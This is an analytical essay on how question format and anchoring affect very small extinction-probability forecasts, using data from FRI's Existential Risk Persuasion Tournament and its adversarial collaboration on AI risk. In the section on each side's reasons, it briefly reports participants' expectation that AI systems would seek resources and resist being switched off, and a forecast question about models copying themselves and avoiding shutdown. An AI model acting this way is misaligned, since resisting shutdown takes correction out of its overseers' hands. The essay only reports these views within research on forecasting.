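# Eliciting very small probabilities of human extinction from generalist forecasters and domain experts

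## The gap between experts and superforecasters, and how the questions were asked

Estimates of the probability of human extinction come mostly from asking people. Human extinction has no historical frequency to measure, and models of single dangers, such as the climate after a nuclear war, don't give a probability of extinction. Researchers therefore ask every member of a panel the same question and report the median answer. Elicitation is the procedure that turns a person's belief into a stated probability. It includes the wording of the question, the answer scale, any examples shown and any payment.

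The largest tournament on the subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that specialists in the various risks gave a median chance of 6% that humans would be extinct by 2100, while generalists with good forecasting records gave 1%. The two groups were further apart on some individual causes. Many of the answers were well below 1%, and few people have practice estimating probabilities that small. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from how the questions were asked, and the rest from what they believe.

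### Who took part

The XPT had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar swaps these two figures in a post on the AI results, written with FRI, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters.

A superforecaster is a generalist who has scored very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, those in the XPT either got the label in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or finished near the top of later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment Inc. Their records are mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years, and nobody has such a record for questions about 2100.

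FRI recruited experts by advertising and by writing to research labs, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. A domain expert is someone with knowledge of the particular risk in question, so a nuclear specialist counts as a domain expert on nuclear war but not on AI. This definition makes the expert groups small, so each AI median comes from about 30 people and each nuclear median from 13. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of its field, since FRI recruited partly among people who already studied existential risk. According to the tournament report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

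Over the four months, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. The final medians still cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they must include forecasts from people who had dropped out.

### The four stages

A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because they depend on prompt feedback about who was right, and questions about extinction cannot provide it. The XPT kept the tournament format and added discussion among participants. Forecasters first worked alone, giving probabilities and, optionally, written reasons. They then worked in teams, with superforecasters and experts separate at first and exchanging views later. Each team wrote a shared document, a "team wiki", with the best case for its median forecast, the case for higher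 and lower numbers, and the points on which members still disagreed. The published medians come from the fourth and last stage, after all the discussion. They are based on individual forecasts, so nobody had to accept a team's number. For dates after 2030, the organisers paid people partly for predicting what other participants would say.

FRI published the full results in 2023 as a working paper of more than 700 pages. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) followed with a journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. It reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

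### What the questions said

The tournament asked forecasters about catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died within it, which at today's population would be over 800 million deaths. Extinction meant that humans died out or that the world population fell below 5,000. Forecasters judged whether each cause would lead to each outcome by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the nuclear questions in full. They used the phrase "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons", which covers terrorism as well as war.

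The threshold of 5,000 is very strict. One team pointed out that uncontacted peoples alone may number about ten thousand, and several teams argued that an attacker would have to hunt down remote groups one by one. A forecaster can therefore expect a terrible century and still put extinction far below one percent.

Participants answered in percentages, and the form accepted decimals. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, which would have been impossible if the form had allowed only whole percentages or hundredths. The lowest superforecaster answer to the same question was 0 at every stage. Either the form accepted zeros or some step in the recording turned a smaller number into zero. The distinction matters little for the median, but a true zero would mean that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind.

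FRI's funders worried that months of written discussion about how a disease might kill everyone would generate dangerous ideas, so the organisers kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after it, without giving reasons. The published medians come from the second survey, which only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed, so each expert median is the middle one of seven answers.

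### Reading the numbers

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI before the end of 2100 was 0.38%, or about a 1 in 263 chance. Odds compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it doesn't, so the odds here are about 262 to 1 against. The two formats give nearly the same number for small probabilities, and people discussing the XPT often say "odds" when they mean "1 in X". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 3.8% is one order of magnitude above 0.38%, and 0.0038% is two below it.

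The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size (or the average of the middle two if the number of answers is even). FRI had good reason to prefer it to the mean. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before the end of 2030 at 21.9%. If the other 87 people had all answered zero, the mean would still have been about 0.25%, some 2,500 times the group's final median. However, the median doesn't show how widely the group's answers were spread.

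The table gives the medians for 2100. The last two columns show the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' (the gap, from here on) and the difference between the two. "Non-anthropogenic" causes are those that humans do not bring about, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Hadshar lists only the superforecasters' median for these.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Gap (ratio) | Difference (points) |
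|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| Extinction, AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.62 |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 0.48 |
| Extinction, engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Extinction, natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 | 0.008 |
| Extinction, non-anthropogenic | – | 0.0043% | – | – |
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 11 |
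| Catastrophe, AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2 | 4 |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe, natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 | −0.15 |

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters on every line except the last, where the two groups roughly agree. The figure of 100 for engineered pathogens looks the most dramatic but has the thinnest support, because it rests on seven experts. Williams reports that the gap on this question widened between the tournament's two surveys, as the superforecasters' median fell by an order of magnitude and the experts' rose slightly.

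For the earlier dates the numbers get much smaller.

| Outcome | Experts, 2030 | Superforecasters, 2030 | Gap | Experts, 2050 | Superforecasters, 2050 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.02% | 0.001% | 20 | 0.12% | 0.01% | 12 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 3.4% | 1.83% | 1.9 |

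For extinction from all causes the superforecasters gave 0.01% by 2030 and 0.3% by 2050. For non-anthropogenic extinction they gave 0.0004% and 0.0014%.

The gap between the groups is generally wider when the probabilities are smaller. On nuclear catastrophe, where both groups stay at half a percent or more, the ratio is about 2 at every date. On extinction by AI, it ranges from 7.9 for 2100 to 200 for 2030. Elicitation may break down at very low probabilities, but the questions with very small answers also leave the most room for honest disagreement, and the medians are consistent with either explanation. As an example of such disagreement, FRI suggests that the nuclear gap widens from 2 for catastrophe to 7.4 for extinction because the groups differ more about nuclear winter (the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause) than about the chance of nuclear conflict.

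### Ratios and percentage points

Experts put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, a difference of 2.62 percentage points. Two forecasts of a candidate's chances, at 50% and 52.6%, are about as far apart, and hardly anyone would call that a disagreement. Yet 3% is nearly eight times 0.38%, while 52.6% is only 1.05 times 50%.

The ratio between two people's probabilities is a better guide to how differently they read the evidence than the gap in percentage points. Under Bayes' theorem, the ordinary rule for updating beliefs, evidence multiplies the odds. To get from 0.38% to 3%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. The same evidence would take someone from 50% to 89%. If the XPT's two groups reported what they believed, they therefore disagree substantially, even though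 their forecasts are less than three percentage points apart.

The gap in percentage points matters for judging how much is at stake in the disagreement. With 8 billion people alive, the 2.62-point gap for 2100 corresponds to about 210 million expected deaths (deaths multiplied by their probability). For 2030 the ratio between the two groups' estimates is far larger, at 200, but the gap is only about 0.02 points, or some 1.6 million expected deaths. The ratio shrinks from 2030 to 2100, while the gap in points grows.

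Percentage-point differences and ratios also rank the disagreements differently. In its announcement, FRI said that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war "in percentage point terms". The ratios between the two groups' extinction forecasts are nearly the same for AI (7.9) and nuclear weapons (7.4), and much higher for engineered pathogens.

Someone who only wants to know which risk to work on first can compare the numbers within each group, and neither measure is much help with that. Both groups ranked AI as the largest extinction risk, although their estimates of it differed eightfold. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave the largest share to AI.

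### The level and the gap

These medians could mislead in two separate ways. As reports of what the groups believe, 3% and 0.38% may both be much too high or both too low. The real gap between the groups' beliefs may also be larger or smaller than a factor of 7.9. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, has acknowledged the first problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers could be high or low relative to the truth, but he insisted that recording them and comparing them with one another is valuable. That position makes sense only if a comparison can be accurate even when the individual numbers are not, which is possible under one condition.

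Logarithms make the condition easy to see, because they turn multiplication into addition. On a log scale every factor of ten is one step, so a form that makes people answer ten times too high moves them up by one step wherever they started. For each group, write

log(stated median) = log(believed median) + shift

where the shift is whatever the elicitation adds or takes away. Subtracting the superforecasters' line from the experts' line gives

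log(stated gap) = log(believed gap) + (experts' shift − superforecasters' shift).

If the two shifts are equal, the bracket is zero and the stated gap equals the believed gap. Suppose that answering in percentages made everyone in the XPT overstate the risk from AI tenfold. The AI experts' real belief would then be 0.3% and the superforecasters' 0.038%, so it would be badly wrong to quote 3% as what AI experts think. The difference between the groups would shrink from 2.62 to 0.26 percentage points, but the ratio would still be 7.9.

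The elicitation can create or hide a gap only if it shifts the two groups' answers by different factors. To produce the whole AI gap, it would have to raise the experts' median by a factor of 7.9 relative to the superforecasters'. It could inflate the experts' answers, deflate the superforecasters', or do both, for example by a factor of 2.8 each. If it instead lowered the experts' relative median by a factor of 7.9, the groups would really differ by a factor of about 62, and the elicitation would have hidden most of that difference.

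The XPT's figures suggest that the level of the forecasts is less stable than the gap between the groups. Hadshar also reports the median forecasts of AI extinction risk by 2100 for just the 78 superforecasters and 21 experts who answered a survey after the tournament. Their median tournament forecasts were 0.225% and 2%, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. Leaving out a few participants lowered both medians by a third or more, while the ratio between them rose from 7.9 to 8.9.

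The totals raise a similar doubt. FRI asked separately about extinction from all causes. For 2050, the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons and non-anthropogenic causes add up to about 0.04%, but their median for the total was 0.3%, seven times as much. Medians need not add up, since the median forecaster on one question may be far from the median on another, and the total also includes pathogens and any other causes. But pathogens cannot explain the gap, because the superforecasters gave them only about 0.012% for the whole period to 2100. Some forecasters probably gave a larger number when the question was broader, without checking it against their other answers.

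Both groups filled in the same form, but it may have shifted their answers by different amounts. The same rule can affect two groups differently if they start from different probabilities. One example is a floor, the smallest nonzero probability that a form permits or that a person habitually uses. If everyone in the XPT had refused to go below 0.1%, the median for extinction by AI before 2030 would have risen from 0.02% to 0.1% among experts, a factor of 5, and from 0.0001% to 0.1% among superforecasters, a factor of 1,000. The 200-fold gap between the groups would have vanished. The XPT's form had no floor that high, but participants may have had floors of their own. Differences in training could also matter. Superforecasters have spent years turning hunches into percentages and seeing their scores, while many of the experts had not, so a scale that misleads one group may not mislead the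 other.

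## The view that the question format produces the numbers

Some readers of the XPT results suspect that the numbers come mostly from asking for answers as percentages. They think an AI expert who answered 3% may not believe the probability is anywhere near 3%, and might have given a far smaller number just as sincerely on a different form. Their main evidence is a survey of the public that FRI ran for comparison with the two panels. When FRI changed the form, the public's median probability of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million.

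### The public survey

FRI recruited its public sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample was 912 college graduates, according to the tournament report. They answered the same extinction questions as the panels, in percentages, and their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from all causes and 2% from AI.

FRI then surveyed the same group again. Respondents first saw ten reference events, whose known frequencies they could compare with the risk in question. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then answered in the 1-in-X format, naming X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage.

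| Public's median for 2100 | Percentages | 1-in-X with reference events | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all causes | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction, AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction by AI corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government could justify enormous spending based on the first estimate but almost none based on the second.

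In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger says that the same group gave both sets of answers, so the difference is unlikely to come from the second survey reaching less worried people. But they all answered in percentages first, and being asked for the same probability again may make people think their first answer was wrong.

FRI had expected the examples to help. Karger thought that people who name a low probability "often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000". He illustrates the problem with a New York Times podcast interview of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he retells it, Khan said that she had to be an optimist about AI and would lean towards a lower risk of extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%, which is five times the median forecast of the XPT's AI experts. This is only one offhand remark,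 but it suggests that the percentage a person gives is a poor guide to how worried they are.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested another reason for the fall. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where the chances lie between about 5% and 95%, and hear "1 in a million" in talk about lotteries. To this commenter, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low, but the equivalent 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on the other, and feel that the answers agree.

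Avital Morris, writing with FRI in 2023 about its research plans, says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. This could explain why the public's percentages were high, but it does not explain why the two surveys differed, since respondents had to think about extinction in both.

The 1-in-X answers are not obviously closer to the truth. A 1 in 15 million chance over the rest of the century is roughly 1 in 1.2 billion a year. At that rate humans could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. The superforecasters' median for non-anthropogenic causes alone, 0.0043%, is about 1 in 23,000, some 650 times the public's figure for all causes. Some respondents may also have misread the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023)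 notes that readers sometimes take the bigger number in "1 in X" for the bigger risk, and a worried person who made that mistake would have written a very large X.

### The format or the examples

One FRI survey asked for percentages without showing reference events, and the other showed reference events and asked for answers in the 1-in-X format. Because the format and the examples changed together, the results can't show how much of the fall in stated probability is a format effect, meaning a change caused by the response format alone.

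People who discussed the result on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, disagreed about this. The commenter who had compared elections with lotteries expected most of the fall to survive even with very few examples. Another thought that a list of very rare events would pull people's answers down more than the switch from percentages would, and offered to bet on it. That second commenter also proposed an experiment that swaps the pairings:

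- One group answers in percentages after seeing rare events, also in percentages: 50% for the coin, 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the newborn president.
- The other group answers in the 1-in-X format after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

The percentage group should give the lower answers if the examples matter more, and the 1-in-X group should if the format matters more. Adding two groups that see no examples, one answering in percentages and one in the 1-in-X format, would let researchers measure each effect separately and see whether the two reinforce each other. Random assignment would also remove the problem that everyone in FRI's surveys answered in percentages first.

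Karger says that FRI surveyed the public again with a new list of examples that left out the rarest events, and that several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. He doesn't say how many did so. The examples mattered for at least those respondents, because someone with a settled belief of 1 in 30 million could have written that number whichever list they saw. The medians from the earlier survey, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, also fit this pattern. They are close to the 1 in 10 million given for a newborn becoming president, as one would expect if people used the rarest examples as a guide.

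### What the lowest answers mean

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. On this account, respondents who had no clear idea of the probability took one from the list, and would have answered differently if shown a different list. Asking for percentages would also anchor people. As the EA Forum commenter put it, "if you see percentages, you anchor to the 1-99 range". Neither survey would then have measured much of what people believed beforehand.

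Karger also considers a more charitable explanation, that these respondents were trying to say that the risk is very low. Someone may be quite sure that extinction is as unlikely as anything on the list but have no particular number in mind, so they naturally choose the lowest one available. When FRI shortens the list, that person gives a different number without having changed their opinion.

If people really meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the original list, they thought it less likely than death by lightning, and the 5% median is far above what they believed. If they were instead anchored, there is no reason to prefer the second answer to the first. Karger says he isn't sure how much to learn from this group.

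FRI's shorter list cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that people will cluster at the bottom of whatever list they see. Letting respondents tick "less likely than everything here" without naming a number would help, because people with a firm opinion that the risk is tiny should tick that box on a long list as well as a short one. Morris mentions a similar method, borrowed from research on perception, in which people say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the chance of a lightning strike. People then don't have to invent a number, although the choice of comparisons could still influence them.

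### From the public to the panels

The public survey bears on the XPT because the public's first answers looked so much like the panels'. The argument goes like this:

1. In percentages, the public's median for extinction from all causes was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For AI it was 2%, between 0.38% and 3%.
2. The same people gave answers hundreds of thousands of times smaller on a different form, so their percentages did not express a stable numerical belief.
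3. The superforecasters and experts also answered in percentages, and nothing about their medians sets them apart from the public's.
4. The panels' numbers may therefore be just as unstable.

Karger accepts a cautious version of this view. He says the public's answers should "give you pause" before you take the panels' 0.3% or 3% as correct. The EA Forum commenter raised a stronger version by asking, "Are the high risk estimates of AI extinction merely an anchoring bias artifact?" People often cite the median AI expert's estimate of a few percent as a reason to take the risk seriously, and the commenter wondered whether the same experts would have become known for an estimate of 1 in 50,000 if the question had been formatted differently.

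The weak point of this view is its assumption that people who give similar answers reached them in similar ways. A member of the public who writes 2% on a short survey may be guessing, while an AI researcher who writes 3% may be reporting a view they still hold after years of argument. To find out, FRI would have to give the panels the second form too, which Karger said in September 2024 it had not yet done. An FRI employee, replying to the commenter in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the panels because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

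The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2030 was one in a million, which counts against the strongest version of the argument because it shows that they could use very small percentages. Their 0.38% for 2100 might still have been different if the question had been asked in a different format.

The panels' resistance to persuasion doesn't prove that their numbers are stable, because people can be stubborn about their reasons for thinking a risk high or low and still be flexible about the number they attach to it. According to Karger, the AI experts' median for 2100 fell from 6% to 3% between the first and last stages of the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Months of discussion and news thus halved the experts' median, while the public's estimate moved by a factor of 600,000 with no discussion.

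### What the argument implies for the gap

Even if the question format changed the panels' answers as much as it changed the public's, the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' answers would stay the same if both groups' answers shifted by the same factor. If both medians for AI fell 600,000-fold, the experts' would be 1 in 20 million and the superforecasters' about 1 in 158 million, still 7.9 times apart.

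The ratio between the public's answers also stayed similar across formats, though this ratio was between two questions rather than two groups. The median for extinction from all causes was 2.5 times the median for AI in percentages and twice the median for AI in the 1-in-X format, even though both medians were nearly six orders of magnitude lower in the 1-in-X format.

The EA Forum commenter thought a new question format would likely affect the experts more than the superforecasters, and offered a hypothetical in which it lowers the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Those reductions would eliminate the gap between the AI medians for 2100, putting the superforecasters at 0.00038% and the experts slightly lower, at 0.0003%. The commenter had no data for either reduction and meant only to show that a reduced effect could still be very large.

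The gap between experts and superforecasters is a factor of 7.9, so it would disappear if the experts' answers moved about 0.9 orders of magnitude further than the superforecasters'. That is about a sixth of the 5.8 orders of magnitude by which the public's answers on AI moved. The FRI employee expects a smaller effect because of the experts' settled views and the superforecasters' training, but these reasons don't establish which group's answers would move further.

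The panels may also have been anchored by earlier forecasts. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven previous estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range of 0 to 10%. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, raised this issue in its 2024 review of the working paper. In a summary quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of that review with the later journal article, The Unjournal asked whether displaying "Prior Forecasts" could have caused substantial anchoring, and which methods are most appropriate for eliciting forecasts of rare events.

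The experts' first-stage median of 6% was close to the most common figure on that list, while the superforecasters' 0.5% was a tenth of that figure. Both groups had the same material, so the list can explain the gap only if it influenced the experts more. It may have done so if superforecasters are better at resisting a suggested number. But the experts may have agreed with the earlier estimates, several of which came from the effective altruism movement, where many of the experts had connections. Many had probably seen those figures before the tournament, and for them, omitting the list from the form would not have removed the anchor.

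## The view that the gap is a real difference in belief

A superforecaster who writes 0.38% and an AI expert who writes 3% may hold different beliefs about the risk. If so, a new answer format would change their numbers but not end their disagreement. Supporters of this view can point out that people's answers on different risks tend to be high or low together, and that the two sides give different reasons. Months of argument in the XPT also left most of the gap in place, and a smaller study that allowed much more discussion had a similar result. None of this evidence comes from varying the format, so the format or people's habits with numbers could also explain it.

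### Answers across different risks

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A virus and a nuclear exchange kill in different ways, but either could end humanity only if institutions failed and the survivors never recovered, so someone who thinks the world is fragile should worry about both. Karger suggested this explanation to 80,000 Hours and added that people may also differ on whether regulators generally respond well.

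A personal habit with numbers would explain the correlation too. One person may write 1% for anything remote and another 0.01%. On a log scale, each stated answer is then the person's belief plus a habit that stays the same from question to question. Suppose that people's beliefs about AI tell you nothing about their beliefs about nuclear war, and that their habits are unrelated to either. The correlation between their stated answers would be

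H / (H + B)

where H is the variance of habits across people and B is the variance of beliefs. If habits vary as much as beliefs, the correlation is 0.5, even though nobody has a general outlook on risk.

The difference between the two groups is harder to explain by habit, because a habit should raise a group's answers by about the same factor wherever the numbers are similar. For a catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters gave nearly the same median for natural pathogens (1%) as for engineered ones (0.8%). Experts gave 0.85% and 3%, so they were close to the superforecasters on natural pathogens but almost four times higher on engineered ones, even though all four numbers are close to 1%. Only seven experts answered, so this is weak evidence, and habit could still account for much of the correlation among individuals. Researchers could test this by adding questions about unlikely events that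 threaten nobody. People who habitually use high numbers should give high answers to those questions too, while people who think the world is fragile would have no reason to.

### What months of argument changed

During the XPT, the gap between the two groups' median probabilities of extinction by AI before 2100 narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, mainly because the experts' median halved. The ratio of the experts' median to the forecasters' fell only from 12 to 7.9, which leaves about 83% of the gap on a log scale. Few of even the most active participants changed their minds, although FRI paid them for persuading others.

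*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people must reach the same probability if they start from identical prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. A lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails. If the two groups started from different assumptions about how the world usually works, the gap is a real difference in belief.

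Poor communication could also have kept the two groups from agreeing. One participant recalled on the EA Forum that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the question, and that their team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". People who barely exchange reasons will keep disagreeing, whether their disagreement is deep or shallow.

The answer format also stayed the same, with everyone giving both their first and final answers in percentages. If that format raised the experts' numbers more than the superforecasters', arguing about AI would not have removed the distortion.

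### The adversarial collaboration on AI

FRI then ran a study with much closer contact between the two sides. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change either side's mind. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put extinction by AI at under 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to answer above 10%.

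The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

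| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of forecasts at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

FRI picked the groups for their disagreement, so the initial ratio of 250 does not estimate how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general. By the end, the ratio was 167, which leaves 93% of the gap on a log scale. Some of even this small change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

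Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations often report small changes. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. So failing to converge is not unusual. But after a median of 80 hours, it is hard to argue that the sceptics had never properly considered the case for concern.

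### The reasons on each side

At the end of the project, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. Each group's summary of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written themselves.

The sceptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and that killing everyone is hard even for something that can kill most people. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group thought that survival would require many things to go right, including a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also expected AI systems to seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever their final goals. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large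 mammals that died out after humans arrived.

One concerned participant called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Some made-up numbers show how far apart they can lead:

- A sceptic thinks that four things must all go wrong before humans die out, and gives each an 18% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%.
- A concerned person thinks that four things must all go right for humans to survive, and gives each a 93% chance on the same basis. The chance of survival is 0.93⁴, or about 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of extinction.

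These results match the two groups' starting medians, and neither person had to name a very small probability along the way.

People sometimes choose a number first and find reasons for it later. The study partly checks for this, because participants also forecast the risk on the assumption that various events had happened by 2030. If their reasons shaped their forecasts, the two groups should react to different news, and they did. Both groups gave a 5% chance that researchers would find a convincing theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. If that happened, the concerned group's median would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. The sceptics reacted more to demonstrations of danger. Their median would rise from 0.1% to 1% if testers found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

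### The best short-run question

The question about this last possibility also did the most to bring the groups together. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would report all three abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with one pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

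| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2100, before knowing the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Weighting the last two differences by that figure gives an expected difference of 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' own log-scale measure, the reduction is about 5%. Most of that reduction comes from the case where testers find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

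The researchers concluded that different expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. That fits a dispute about the longer term, but the effect is also small partly because the sceptics' estimates are so low. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. If the stated 0.1% is wrong, the measured value of a question about the years to 2030 is wrong too.

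### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included AI causing human extinction, the human population falling by at least half, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
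| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% | 0.25 |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The sceptics' probabilities for the three periods add up to more than their total because they are medians. A habit of writing low numbers doesn't easily explain the sceptics' answers, since they gave higher probabilities than the concerned group for both later periods. People are also more used to percentages like 30% and 40% than to fractions of 1%, so the near agreement is less likely to come from a misleading answer format. If the sceptics had thought AI basically harmless, they should also have given a low total for the thousand years. They seem instead to expect much of the danger later. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date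 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

Karger concluded that the two sides disagree strongly about timing. The data support this for bad outcomes in general but not for extinction, because most of the narrowing of the gap came from the wider definition of a bad outcome. For the period before 2100, the ratio between the groups' estimates was 167 for existential catastrophe and 4.6 for the wider set of bad outcomes. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio for the wider set from 4.6 to 1.3. On a log scale, the wider definition produced about three quarters of the narrowing and the longer period about a quarter.

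The sceptics also had very different outcomes in mind. Their medians for the three ways AI might cause extinction by 2100 (deliberate misuse by people, intention on the AI's part, or accident) add up to 0.06%, so nearly all of their 7.6% must come from outcomes that humanity survives. For AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group gave 12%, which is 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. The thousand-year comparison has no separate figure for extinction, so the sceptics may think extinction is likely but distant, or they may expect AI to make life much worse without killing everyone.

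The ratio also can't vary as much when both numbers are large. If one group says 30%, another group's estimate can be at most about 3.3 times as high, but if the first group says 0.1%, the other's can be up to 1,000 times as high.

### Whether the size of the gap means anything

The evidence makes it unlikely that the two sides have the same expectations and only report them differently. But it doesn't show that experts think extinction by AI is eight times as likely as superforecasters do, because people on either side may have no good way to choose between 0.1% and 0.001%.

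If the percentage form distorted everyone's answers in the same way, so that their real beliefs were the squares of what they wrote, the experts' 3% would become 0.09% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.0014%, a difference of a factor of about 62. If the real beliefs were the square roots, they would be 17% and 6%, a difference of less than a factor of three. In either case, the experts would still be the more worried group and could give the same reasons. People who were more worried about AI could also be more worried about nuclear war, and months of argument could fail to change anyone's mind. The answers about the next thousand years show that the sceptics would use large percentages when they thought them right, but they don't show what the sceptics meant by very small ones.

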